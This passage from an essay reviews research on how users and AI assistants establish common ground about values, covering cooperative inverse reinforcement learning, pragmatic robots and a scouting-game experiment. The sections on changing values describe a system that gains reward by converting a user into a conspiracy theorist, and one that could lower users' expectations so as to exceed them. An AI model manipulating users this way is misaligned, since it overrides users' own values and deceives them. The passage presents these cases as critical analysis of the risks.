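The film story shows why the last two levels are worth separating. Suppose the user reads the notes, finds them correct and closes the file, but the assistant has no record of this. When an emergency arrives, the assistant holds the reply until the user confirms that exceptions are allowed. The user thinks the matter is settled and doesn't look at the inbox until after the deadline. Both had the right priorities, and the user knew it, but the student still got no answer in time.

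Values can also match by luck. An assistant might grant an extension to anyone who hasn't asked for one before. A student with a family emergency asks for the first time and gets one, as the user would have wanted. But the user doesn't know about the rule, and the assistant has no estimate of how much the user cares about hardship. When the next student with an emergency asks, the assistant refuses because that student has asked once before.

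Partners can also have common ground about values that don't match. Suppose a university configures the assistant to put equal treatment first, while the user puts care first. The assistant tells the user that it won't grant exceptions itself but will pass on any request that mentions an emergency. The user agrees and handles those requests personally. They still rank the values differently, but both know it, and the user knows when to step in. This may work better in practice than the lucky match.

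### How much a task needs

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes earlier work by Dillenbourg and colleagues on what leads people to establish something as common ground. It depends on how likely the other person is to lack the information, how much effort it takes to share, and how serious the consequences are if it isn't shared. A rough version for values is that the assistant should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that it would make the wrong trade-off, *L* is the effort needed to correct the mistake, and *c* is the effort of asking.

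Suppose *p* is 5% and asking takes two minutes of the user's time. If a wrongly refused extension takes ten hours to fix, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If a newsletter in the wrong folder takes one minute to move, the expected loss is three seconds, and asking would be a nuisance. For the newsletter, the assistant only needs to mostly act on the user's priorities, because the user will see the results and can easily undo them.

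The weak point in this calculation is *p*, the assistant's estimate of the chance that it is wrong. In the original email case, the user had refused every earlier request, so the assistant might have put *p* at one in a thousand. The expected loss would have been 36 seconds, and the assistant would have sent the refusal without asking. An assistant that has misjudged its user's priorities may also misjudge how likely it is to be wrong. When mistakes are serious and hard to undo, the user should know in advance what the assistant takes those priorities to be, rather than rely on it to notice when it might be wrong.

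Mutual knowledge matters most when partners must act on their expectations of each other and have no time to ask. In the scouting game, a commander who follows the robots through a supposedly safe area needs to know that they prioritize checking for devices over saving time. The robots also need to know that the commander is counting on this, or they might treat a quick look as good enough.

### Where values differ from figures and films

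Agreement on priorities is harder to check than agreement on a Tangram figure. The figures are on cards, so anyone can see at the end of a round whether the partners meant the same one. But if a user says "be kind but consistent" and the assistant answers "understood", that answer would be just as appropriate however much weight the assistant gave to kindness. The user can see which one the assistant gives up only when kindness and consistency conflict.

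People also seem to check agreement on reasons less carefully than agreement on decisions. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Monk in which participants worked on the layout of a bank. A shared space for recording their work helped them remember the arguments for their solutions but did not significantly affect how well they remembered the solutions. The suggested explanation is that without the shared space, participants still made sure they agreed on a solution but let an argument stand unless someone clearly objected. This is a problem for aligning on values, since a user's priorities are usually in the arguments.

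Nobody can point at a priority as Ann could point at the candle. Even pointing works only if the other person can see what the speaker sees. *Dissecting Common Ground* examines a misunderstanding in a teaching hospital's operating room, where trainees had to learn to recognize the structures that others were pointing out. For priorities, the closest equivalent to the candle is probably a trade-off that both partners can see. If a user overturns a refusal and the assistant records the change, the user can later say "treat this one like the request in March". But the March request alone doesn't show which of its features mattered.

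Community membership is also a weaker basis for inferring common ground about values. Clark argues that personality traits are a poor basis for common ground, because people have them to different degrees and don't seem to try to establish mutual beliefs about them. The weights people give to values also vary by degree. An assistant that knows someone is a teacher may know which values to expect, but it can infer much less about how the teacher trades them off.

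The director in the experiment could see which figure came next, whereas a user who has never had to choose between consistency and care may not have decided which matters more. The conversation then helps the user decide. If the assistant suggests that a refusal would be fair to the other students, the user may adopt that reason mainly because the assistant offered it first.

Finally, it made no difference in the experiment whose description the pair adopted, as long as both accepted it. But users have the last word on their own priorities, so the system has to change its estimate if they disagree with it. This authority doesn't extend to what the system may do to other people. The principle of least collaborative effort can work against the user here, because correcting a nearly accurate summary is more work than letting it pass, and a busy user may simply approve it. The system should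 treat such approval as weak evidence and keep testing its estimate.

### How users notice and repair value conflicts

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied 12 people from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, the participants kept diaries of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. Each participant then joined one of four workshops, which lasted about three hours, to work out which values were at stake and design better ways to intervene.

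Participants noticed that something had gone wrong but seldom noticed a value as such. One asked for advice on handling distress among study participants, and the model suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis conflicted with that study's approach. Another asked broadly about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. A third was annoyed that ChatGPT called its code fixes bulletproof when they didn't work. In the workshops, participants connected their experiences to values such as research integrity, intellectual humility and human care.

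Most of their repairs addressed the output. They reworded prompts, added examples, used angry language, or started a new chat to get away from earlier prompts. One participant spent longer prompting for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it by hand. Others didn't try to fix anything, and several groups thought it was legitimate to stop using the model when the model conflicted with their ethical commitments.

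These repairs can produce a better answer without creating any common ground about values. Starting a new chat may even erase whatever the old one established. People may also make less effort with machines. In a study by Corti and Gillespie, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI.

The workshop study can't show how common such conflicts are. Arzberger and colleagues recruited a small group through personal networks. They also defined misalignment broadly enough to include invented references, so many diary entries may record ordinary errors. Participants often had trouble connecting an incident to a value, and only one group explicitly discussed a trade-off, between reliability and sustainability. Participants proposed tools such as sliders for competing values, but nobody tested them, and some participants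 didn't want the extra work. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that systems should involve users selectively, for example when the stakes are high or a value is clearly relevant, which fits the argument from expected costs.

### When partners agree too soon

More agreement doesn't always improve the work. In *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026) picture a task as a disk, with the problem at the centre and the possible solutions around the edge. Distance from the centre represents progress, and direction represents the kind of solution the partners are pursuing. Partners can differ over whether they understand each other, whether they want to move forward, and which direction to take. If they agree on everything, they may go almost straight to the edge and settle for a mediocre solution. Some disagreement about direction slows them down but makes them consider more alternatives.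 Li and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems should sometimes introduce friction, for example by delaying a critical confirmation.

Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument without an experiment, and describe the geometry as a metaphor. Part of their conclusion depends on that metaphor. They infer that the process and the outcome are independent because distance and direction are independent on a disk, which won't convince anyone who would draw the task differently. Still, it is easy to believe that a like-minded team may stop looking too early.

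For values, it matters what the partners disagree about. An assistant that fully shares the user's priorities can still suggest something the user hadn't considered, such as a three-day grace period for every student, and the user gains an option without losing anything. But if the assistant silently gives hardship less weight than the user does, the user gets worse decisions and no second opinion. An assistant with different priorities could be useful if it openly argued for the students who met the deadline, because the user could then account for those priorities when weighing its advice.

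### Doubts about the theory

The psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues argue that people often ignore common ground. In their experiments, listeners followed instructions about objects on shelves, and some of the objects were hidden from the speaker. The listeners often looked at a hidden object first, and sometimes reached for it, even though the speaker couldn't have meant it. Clark reports related evidence from Fussell and Krauss, who asked students at Columbia University how many of their fellow students could name various public figures. The estimates were accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.95. But the students who could name General Alexander Haig, about half of them, thought he was much easier to identify than the other students did.

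Other experiments have found that listeners do separate shared from private information when they interpret questions. Partners in conversation can also correct many egocentric mistakes almost immediately, but mistakes about values may last longer. A user who assumes that anyone would make an exception for an emergency may not learn otherwise until the AI has sent a refusal. If Keysar is right, people working with AI systems need to state their priorities more explicitly than feels natural.

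Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, also psychologists, argue that much coordination in dialogue is automatic. Hearing a word or sentence pattern makes people more likely to use it, which helps align speakers' understanding without either working out what the other knows. This could explain some of the efficiency gained in the Tangram task. Pickering and Garrod accept that people also repair misunderstandings deliberately, so their dispute with Clark is largely about how often people need to reason about common ground. Automatic coordination could be misleading when it concerns values, because an assistant that picks up the phrase "care first" from its user will sound as if it agrees, whether or not it acts accordingly on the next request.

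Poelitz and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to aim for mutual knowledge and beliefs between people and language models. Models can settle on shared terms with their users, but they might do this just by repeating words, with no shared goal or plan. Poelitz and colleagues instead look for common ground in successful joint action, which requires only that the system keep track of what the partners have established and act on it.

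Human partners cannot directly observe each other's beliefs. As Clark points out, only an all-knowing observer could confirm that something is common ground, and each partner acts on their own belief that it is. A user who relies on an assistant's "understood" takes the same kind of risk as someone who relies on a colleague's nod. But the user has learned over a lifetime what people tend to do after they nod, and much of that experience may not apply to a language model.

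## How a user and a system infer each other's values

An assistant can't directly observe a user's priorities, and the user can't directly observe what the assistant thinks they are, so each has to infer this from what the other does. Most research models this as a game between a human and a "robot", which can mean any AI system, and most results come from simulations.

### One reward that only the human knows

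Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Formally, the game is a tuple, M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The scouting game provides an example of each part.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the scouting game |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | Where the scouts are and what they have found |
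| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions open to the human and the robot | Accepting or rejecting a route; proposing one |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How likely a path is to be blocked |
| Θ | Possible value settings, each written θ | Possible sets of four weights |
| R | Reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | A route's weighted total |
| P₀ | Probability of each starting state and value setting | How common each set of weights is among commanders |
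| γ | How much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 | How much a find counts if it comes late |

The game starts with a state and a value setting, θ, drawn at random from a distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. On each turn, both players see the current state, act, and see each other's action.

In the game, unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot always aims to earn reward for the human, so only its estimate of θ changes. The human has a reason to teach the robot, because a more accurate estimate earns more reward for both of them.

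### Learning from a noisy choice

To learn from a choice, the robot needs a rule for how people choose. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, use one from psychology and econometrics, in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't:

P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(β × utility of the choice under θ)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

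The robot's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each value setting. After each choice it multiplies the probability of each setting by how likely that setting made the choice, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(choice | θ) × old belief in θ

Suppose the scouts propose a detour, and the commander rejects it in favour of the direct route. The scouts consider two value settings, time first and resources first, and initially give each a 50% probability. The direct route is worth 2 points more than the detour to a time-first commander, and 2 points less to a resources-first commander. At β = 1, a time-first commander rejects the detour with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and a resources-first commander does so with probability 0.12. The probability the scouts assign to time first therefore rises from 50% to 88%.

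| | After one rejection | After two |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 88% | 98% |
| β = 0.5 | 73% | 88% |

The commander does the same thing in both rows, but the scouts learn less at β = 0.5 because they expect the commander to make more mistakes. The result depends only on β times the difference in utility, so a careless person with strong preferences looks just like a careful person with weak ones.

### What the user finds out

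The commander learns nothing new from the rejection, since commanders already know their own priorities. The commander's second-order estimate, of what the scouts think those priorities are, may not change either. The scouts may have gone from 50% to 88% while the commander doesn't know whether they learned anything or just treated the rejection as a single order.

To find out whether the scouts have learned a lesson, the commander has to know how they learn or watch what they do next, and only some actions are informative. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 50% chance that they have learned it. If the next stretch has only one path, the scouts will take it either way, and the estimate stays at 50%. If they reach a fork, they might propose the direct route 90% of the time if they have learned the lesson and 50% of the time if they haven't. Seeing them propose it would raise the estimate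 to 64%. Until the scouts do something informative, the commander may repeat a lesson they have already learned or rely on one they haven't.

### Teaching by choice of action

People who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to choose differently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies, and θ is the weight the human gives to paperclips, with the rest going to staples. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

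A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer from two staples that the human generally prefers them, and would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. So a person may need to do a task slightly less well to show the robot what they value.

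Fisac and colleagues call such choices pedagogic, and call a robot pragmatic if it expects them. In their cooking example, the human wants soup but the robot thinks the human wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. At one point the human waits. A literal robot, which assumes that people act as if it already knew the recipe, doesn't infer that the human wants soup. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it helps make soup.

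In computed games with no human participants, the pragmatic robot and simulated pedagogic human made the right dish 97% of the time with four recipes and β = 5, compared with 46% for the standard method. At β = 1, the figures fell to 29% and 24% because the simulated human's choices were too random to teach the robot much.

The human in this model has to know what the robot currently believes. Waiting is a good move only if the human realizes that the robot is leaning towards salad. Fisac and colleagues accept that people can't observe the robot's beliefs directly, but assume that people can compute them or infer them from its behaviour, and treat any errors as random noise in people's choices. However, people can also be consistently wrong. A user who mistakenly thinks the assistant already puts emergencies first sees no reason to teach it. Choosing more carefully won't help, because the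 user's choices are already sensible given what they think the assistant knows.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' best pair of policies also assumes that both players can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, which the researchers call infeasible in reality. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated rounds instead and gives efficient algorithms that let each player learn near-optimal policies without central control. But this requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which few users would do.

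### Helping the user read the system

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose that a robot explain its current estimate of a person's values, because tracking the robot's beliefs may be too hard for people in some settings. The robot could list what matters under that estimate and by how much, or demonstrate what it would do. To test whether the person has understood, they suggest methods such as asking the person to act out what would be best under the robot's estimate. They planned an experiment to compare the explanations, and expected lists to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations in complex ones.

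A question can also reveal what the asker believes. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a robot that chooses questions both to learn from a person and to show what it has learned. If it asks someone to compare ways of carrying dishes at different heights, they will think it is unsure about height.

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) provides some evidence from a user study that this sort of feedback helps. Participants taught a robot significantly better when its feedback took into account what they had meant to teach, and they improved faster than participants whose feedback covered only performance. However, they were teaching concepts, which are probably easier to check than priorities.

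### Modelling the user's estimate

In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that the human can read the robot's belief. Their model uses separate sets of probabilities for the robot's belief about the human's values and the human's estimate of that belief. The human follows the noisy-choice rule but relies on the estimate, which may be wrong.

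A method called a particle filter updates the estimate. It keeps 100 guesses about what the robot believes, and on each turn it does three things:

1. It updates every guess by the robot's learning rule, given what both players just did.
2. It gives more weight to guesses that explain the robot's next action well.
3. It copies guesses in proportion to their weights, so bad guesses tend to disappear.

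If the robot reaches for the spinach, for example, guesses that it expects soup lose weight.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks. In ChefWorld, the human and the robot each pick an ingredient on every turn, and only the human knows the dish. In GridWorld, they move around a grid with points that the human likes or dislikes. In ten runs with β = 1 and 200 steps, the method on average brought the robot closer to the human's true values than three alternatives did. One alternative used the same kind of noisy human but left out the second-order estimate, so that estimate seems to have helped.

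In a separate ChefWorld test of 500 steps, they varied β and started the human with a random estimate of the robot's belief.

| β | When the human's estimate settled close to the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| 10 | About step 80 |
| 5 | About step 140 |
| 1 | About step 260 |
| 0.5 | Never |

At β = 0.5, the human acted so randomly that the robot could learn little, and the robot's mistaken updates kept it from showing the human what it believed.

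The most important result for common ground is that agreement between the two beliefs did not guarantee value alignment. The human's estimate matched the robot's belief soonest at β = 10, but the robot ended up less confident in the human's true values than at β = 5. The human can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is wrong, like the user who reads the assistant's notes and finds mistakes in them.

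For the robot to get the values right, the human's actions must keep favouring the true setting over every alternative. Li, Shi and colleagues express this as a sum over turns that has to grow without limit:

Σ log [P(action | true θ) / P(action | other θ)] → ∞

In the scouting example, each rejected detour adds 2 to this sum at β = 1 and 1 at β = 0.5. A choice that both kinds of commander are equally likely to make adds nothing, however often the scouts see it.

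Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that highly rational humans are worse at choosing actions that teach, but they didn't test this explanation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar when they varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed moderate rationality, because if it assumes perfect choices, many value settings predict the same path.

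All the humans in Li, Shi and colleagues' experiments were simulated, and they were unusually well informed. The particle filter uses the robot's own rules for learning and acting, so the simulated human knows exactly how the robot works and lacks only its current belief. The robot updates as though the human's estimate of that belief were already correct. At best, then, the results show that someone who understands the algorithm can work out what it has learned after 80 to 260 turns. Users won't correct an email assistant that many times to find out what it has learned about family emergencies, so it would be better for the assistant to tell them directly.

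### A wrong model of the user

A pragmatic robot, which assumes that people choose their actions to teach it, can infer too much from a choice. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches someone walk on the pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pragmatic robot concludes that it is forbidden, because a person trying to teach the robot would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. But the person may have been thinking only about where they were going.

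Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where both players have the same payoff, a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help. A human who teaches the literal robot also does at least as well as a literal human would with it. If a designer doesn't know which kind of person will use the robot, the literal robot is the safer choice.

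Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who moved through grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them. Even from people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the costs slightly better than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't significant. Only 70% of the people in the teaching group fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When they simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, but it was still more accurate than the literal robot, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

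A more accurate model of people might not solve this. Milli and Dragan showed with a small example that a model can be better at predicting people's actions but worse at inferring their aims. When they gave the pragmatic robot a model that fitted the participants much more closely, its performance did not improve.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot with a case in which the literal one can't learn in time. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks and have already stacked two. One shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A block at the side is the only good move for a human who wants the first shape, but someone who wanted the second might also start there, so the move is weak evidence of which shape the human wants.

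If the literal robot starts with belief *b* in the first shape, its belief after seeing the block at the side can't exceed 2*b* / (1 + *b*), however rational it assumes the human is. A starting belief of 25% rises to at most 40%, so the robot puts the last block on top and finishes the wrong shape. No move by the human would have prevented this. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have put a block on top to signal it, so it gets the first shape right from any starting belief.

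Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. That is true of people who know they can signal, but someone who wants the second shape and doesn't know about the signal may well start at the side. The pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape, whereas the literal robot that started at 25% would have built the right one. The proof also covers only games in which every goal has its own signal, signalling doesn't reduce the reward, and both players can compute the robot's belief.

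A signal can be ambiguous. Fisac and colleagues point out that pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either convention works if both partners expect it. A new user can't work out from the mathematics which convention the robot is using, so the partners would have to establish it through grounding.

### Values the system didn't consider

Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the candidate values the system started with, even if all of them are wrong. If the commander rejected the detour because it crosses a graveyard, the scouts would still become 88% sure that the commander cares most about time.

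*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates β along with the person's values. If no candidate set of values explains what the person did, β is low for all of them, a sign that the robot may be missing something.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee. The robot had a measure for the cup's distance from a laptop but none for its distance from the person's body. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot correctly inferred their aim with high confidence in ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they kept it away from their bodies, the robot's confidence was low, as it should have been. From another starting position, however, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly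 inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

In another test, 12 other people each pushed the arm once to correct its path. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had a measure for what they were correcting. But the corrections it couldn't explain also changed the path in ways it did measure, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't mean to teach it.

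*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a deeper objection. Assistance games, another name for these cooperative games, assume that the person has a utility function for the system to estimate. If some of a person's values share no common scale, there may be no such function, and a system that is unsure which function is right still assumes that one exists. Bobu and colleagues' method might detect a problem, since the person's choices would fit every candidate badly. But a low β doesn't show whether the person was careless, cared about something missing from the list, or had no fixed trade-off.

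### Values that change

The original game also assumes that θ stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) lets θ change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but if he does, he will become a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Suppose the system maximizes total reward, with each step scored by Bob's preferences at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so over three or more steps the system does best by converting Bob and then showing him the conspiracy theories he now wants.

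Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person should judge the results. If only the initial version counts, someone who starts out as a conspiracy theorist stays one, and the system will pull them back if they change their mind. If only the final version counts, any persuasion that works is acceptable. Planning less far ahead removes some of the system's reasons to influence people but not all, since the system is rewarded for clickbait immediately. They conclude that all eight rules risk either undesirable influence or excessive caution, in some cases so much caution that the system can do nothing.

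### Alignment by changing the user

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems influence their users deliberately. The system keeps an estimate of the user's internal state, such as trust, expectations and comfort, and predicts how its actions will change that state. It earns reward for progress on the task and for the user's satisfaction. For example, a robot might work more slowly for a while to win back a user's trust.

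Tsoi and colleagues recognize that a system able to influence people for the better can also manipulate them. They argue that this influence exists whether or not anyone models it, and that modelling it makes safeguards possible, such as a limit on how fast the system may change a user's trust, though they leave those safeguards to future work. They also suggest that a system might sometimes pleasantly surprise users by exceeding low expectations. However, a system rewarded for user satisfaction could lower those expectations first in order to exceed them.

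Their evidence is a small case study in which students steered a walking robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions still rated the competent driving as more competent, with a correlation of 0.69. This supports the uncontroversial claim that a robot's behaviour affects how people see it, but the study didn't test whether a robot can change what people value.

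Suppose the user in the email case gives care a weight of 0.7 and consistency 0.3, and the assistant does the reverse. After six months of refusals sent in the user's name, the user adopts the assistant's weights. Their values now match, but this is no evidence that the assistant can follow its user's values, because it has learned nothing about the user. If the user's old priorities return, the mismatch will too.

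Whether the change is objectionable depends on how it happened. If the assistant showed the user that many students in similar trouble had met the deadline, and the user thought it over and became stricter, that seems fine. It is worse if the user just got used to the refusals. The most cautious of Carroll and colleagues' eight rules separates these cases fairly well. It allows a system to act only in ways that every version of the person would like at least as much as inaction. The user of six months ago would have objected to the refusals, but would probably have wanted to know about the other students.

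The rule is too strict for general use because one version of the person can veto a change that all the others welcome. It also requires defining "doing nothing," which is hard for an assistant that someone uses every day. A study can at least record the user's and the system's priorities at both the start and the end. If the priorities have moved closer together, it can then report whose changed.

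## Comparing the weights that user and system give to each goal

The simulated humans in most of these models know exactly how their robot learns. Yuan and colleagues instead had students play the commander in the scouting game. They measured how well the scouts worked out the commander's weights, and how well the commander worked out what the scouts had concluded. Their study is still the fullest attempt to measure both.

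### The game

The three scouts have to cross a map of 20 by 20 tiles from the bottom right corner to the top left. Each tile stays hidden until a scout comes near it. Before the game, the researchers gave each commander one of seven sets of weights for the four goals. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except resources. The weights stayed on the commander's screen throughout.

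In each round, every scout proposed a route and the commander accepted or rejected each one, so there were eight possible replies. A scout followed an accepted route as far as the terrain allowed. After a rejection, it made a new plan from the team's updated estimate without asking again. If scouts had asked again, the commander could have kept rejecting routes until the right one came up, which would have been close to controlling the scouts directly.

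The scouts proposed whatever plan they currently thought best instead of asking about the routes they were least sure of. Answers to such questions would have taught them the most, but Yuan and colleagues thought asking them would make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they believed. If all three scouts propose routes that ignore suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can see that something is wrong.

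Because the scouts plan with their current estimate of the commander's weights, that estimate is also what they pursue.

### Learning from yes and no

The scouts start by giving each goal a weight of 0.25. They assume that the commander is more likely to accept a route if plans that include it score better than plans that don't:

P(accept | w) = exp(β₁ w·f₁) / [exp(β₁ w·f₁) + exp(β₁ w·f₀)]

Here w is the set of four weights, f₁ is the expected result on each goal with the route, and f₀ is the expected result without it. The product w·f is the weighted total from the routes example, and β₁ works like β in the noisy-choice rule. After each reply, the scouts shift their weights slightly to make that reply more probable. They keep a single best estimate rather than a probability for every candidate set of weights.

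They then consider what the commander could have replied instead. They assume that the commander knows how the first step works and tends to choose the reply that brings their estimate closest to the truth:

P(reply | w\*) ∝ exp(−β₂ × d²)

In this formula, w\* is the commander's true set of weights, and d is the distance between w\* and the estimate the scouts would reach after that reply.

As an invented example, suppose one scout proposes a fast route and another proposes a slow route to a suspicious device. If the commander accepts only the fast route, the first step of the scouts' update raises their weight for time from 0.25 to 0.40. Accepting both raises it to 0.30. If we consider only the weight for time, a commander whose true weight is 0.6 should accept only the fast route, because that leaves the scouts' estimate 0.2 from the truth instead of 0.3. A commander whose true weight is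 0.3 should accept both. So when the commander accepts only the fast route, the scouts can infer that the true weight is probably above 0.35, the midpoint of the two possible estimates, and they raise their estimate further.

This makes them pragmatic robots, which Milli and Dragan found to have a weakness when people aren't trying to teach. All the participants played with the same learning method, so comparing the groups can't show whether the second step helped.

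### Two distances

The study compares three sets of weights: the commander's own, the scouts' estimate of the commander's weights, and the commander's estimate of the scouts' estimate. It uses two distances, one between the scouts' estimate and the commander's own weights, and the other between the scouts' estimate and the commander's estimate of it.

To measure the second distance, the researchers regularly asked commanders to set four sliders, adding up to 100%, to show how important they thought the scouts considered each goal. The scouts didn't use the answers. These made-up numbers show how the two distances can differ:

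| Goal | Commander's weights | Scouts' estimate | Commander's estimate of the scouts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save time | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Investigate devices | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Explore the map | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Collect resources | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The scouts weigh the goals almost correctly, but the commander thinks they mainly want gold. The commander may therefore keep rejecting routes that pass near gold, to correct a mistake the scouts haven't made.

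If both distances were zero, the scouts would know the commander's priorities and the commander would know what the scouts had learned. Mutual knowledge would also require the scouts to know that the commander knew this, which the study did not measure.

### Kendall's tau

Yuan and colleagues measured both distances with Kendall's tau, a score for how similar two rankings are. Four goals form six pairs. For each pair, one checks whether both rankings put the same goal first:

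τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score 0 on average. In the table, the scouts' ranking matches the commander's except that exploration and devices are swapped. Five pairs agree and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The commander's estimate of the scouts' ranking gets three pairs right and three wrong, so its tau is 0.

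When no goals are tied, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2. A τ of 0.5 therefore means 75% of pairs are in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the experiment found

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned psychology students from two University of California campuses to three groups, which differed only in how the scouts explained their proposals. In the no-explanation group, the scouts only said which route they proposed. In the brief-explanation group, they also gave the main benefit, such as the route being in the top 1% for saving time. In the full-explanation group, they added the drawbacks, such as less exploration and fewer resources, and described how their own weights were changing. The main analysis covers 135 participants, 45 in each group.

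| | No explanation | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate against commander's weights (tau) | About 0.2 | About 0.4 | About 0.5 |
| Pairs in the right order, if there are no ties | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| When the scouts' estimate settled | 25% of the game | 25% | 25% |
| Did commanders' estimates of the scouts' weights improve? | No | Yes | Yes |
| When commanders' estimates settled | – | 75% of the game | 50% |
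| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

Games lasted about 16 rounds, so the scouts' estimates settled after about four rounds, or at most 12 yes-or-no answers, which is fast enough to be useful. But they were still well short of a complete match, and extra rounds didn't close the gap. Yuan and colleagues write that the scouts in every group correctly ranked at least 60% of the goals' importance a quarter of the way through. That figure appears to be the share of pairs put in the right order in the group without explanations, so it is only ten percentage points better than guessing.

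Commanders who received no explanations understood the scouts no better at the end of the game than at the start, despite watching them throughout. Commanders who received full explanations estimated the scouts' weights most accurately, but the scouts learned about as much from commanders who received brief ones.

Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Commanders may have been too busy with the map and three sets of messages to use the extra detail, or eight possible replies may have been too few for the detail to matter. I find the second reason more convincing, because better second-order estimates are of limited use if the user can't act on them. A commander who knew that the scouts gave gold 0.2 too much weight had no way to tell them so, and could only reject another route.

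Every five rounds, the researchers also asked commanders how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. They found no significant difference in trust between the groups. Since the scouts always reached their destination, commanders may have had little reason to distrust them, however well or badly they had learned the weights.

There is fairly strong evidence that explanations are better than none, but weaker evidence that full explanations are better than brief ones. For commanders' estimates, the p-values for full versus brief explanations were between 0.019 and 0.031 at three points in the game. With three pairs of groups to compare, a standard correction would require a value below about 0.017. The researchers also removed 13 of 148 participants, seven of them from the full-explanation group, because their alignment scores were unusually high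 or low. Removing people based on the outcome being studied can make differences between groups look clearer than they are.

### Understanding the scouts or understanding the routes

Explanations could have helped the scouts learn in two ways. They might have shown commanders what the scouts believed, so that commanders knew what to correct. Or they might just have told commanders what each route would achieve, which would help commanders judge the routes better even without common ground about values.

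A quarter of the way through the game, scouts that gave explanations already had better estimates of the commanders' weights than scouts that gave none. But commanders' estimates of the scouts' weights did not yet differ significantly between the groups, and the brief-explanation group's estimates were better than the no-explanation group's only at the end of the game. So the scouts' early gains probably came mostly from commanders understanding the routes.

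The second distance also has a weakness as a measure of understanding. Suppose the commander assumes that the scouts have understood everything and sets the sliders to the commander's own weights. The score will be 0.67 instead of 0, because that is how closely the scouts' ranking matches the commander's. The commander gets a better score without learning anything about the scouts, because the scouts have learned about the commander. People make assumptions like this, as the Columbia students did about General Haig.

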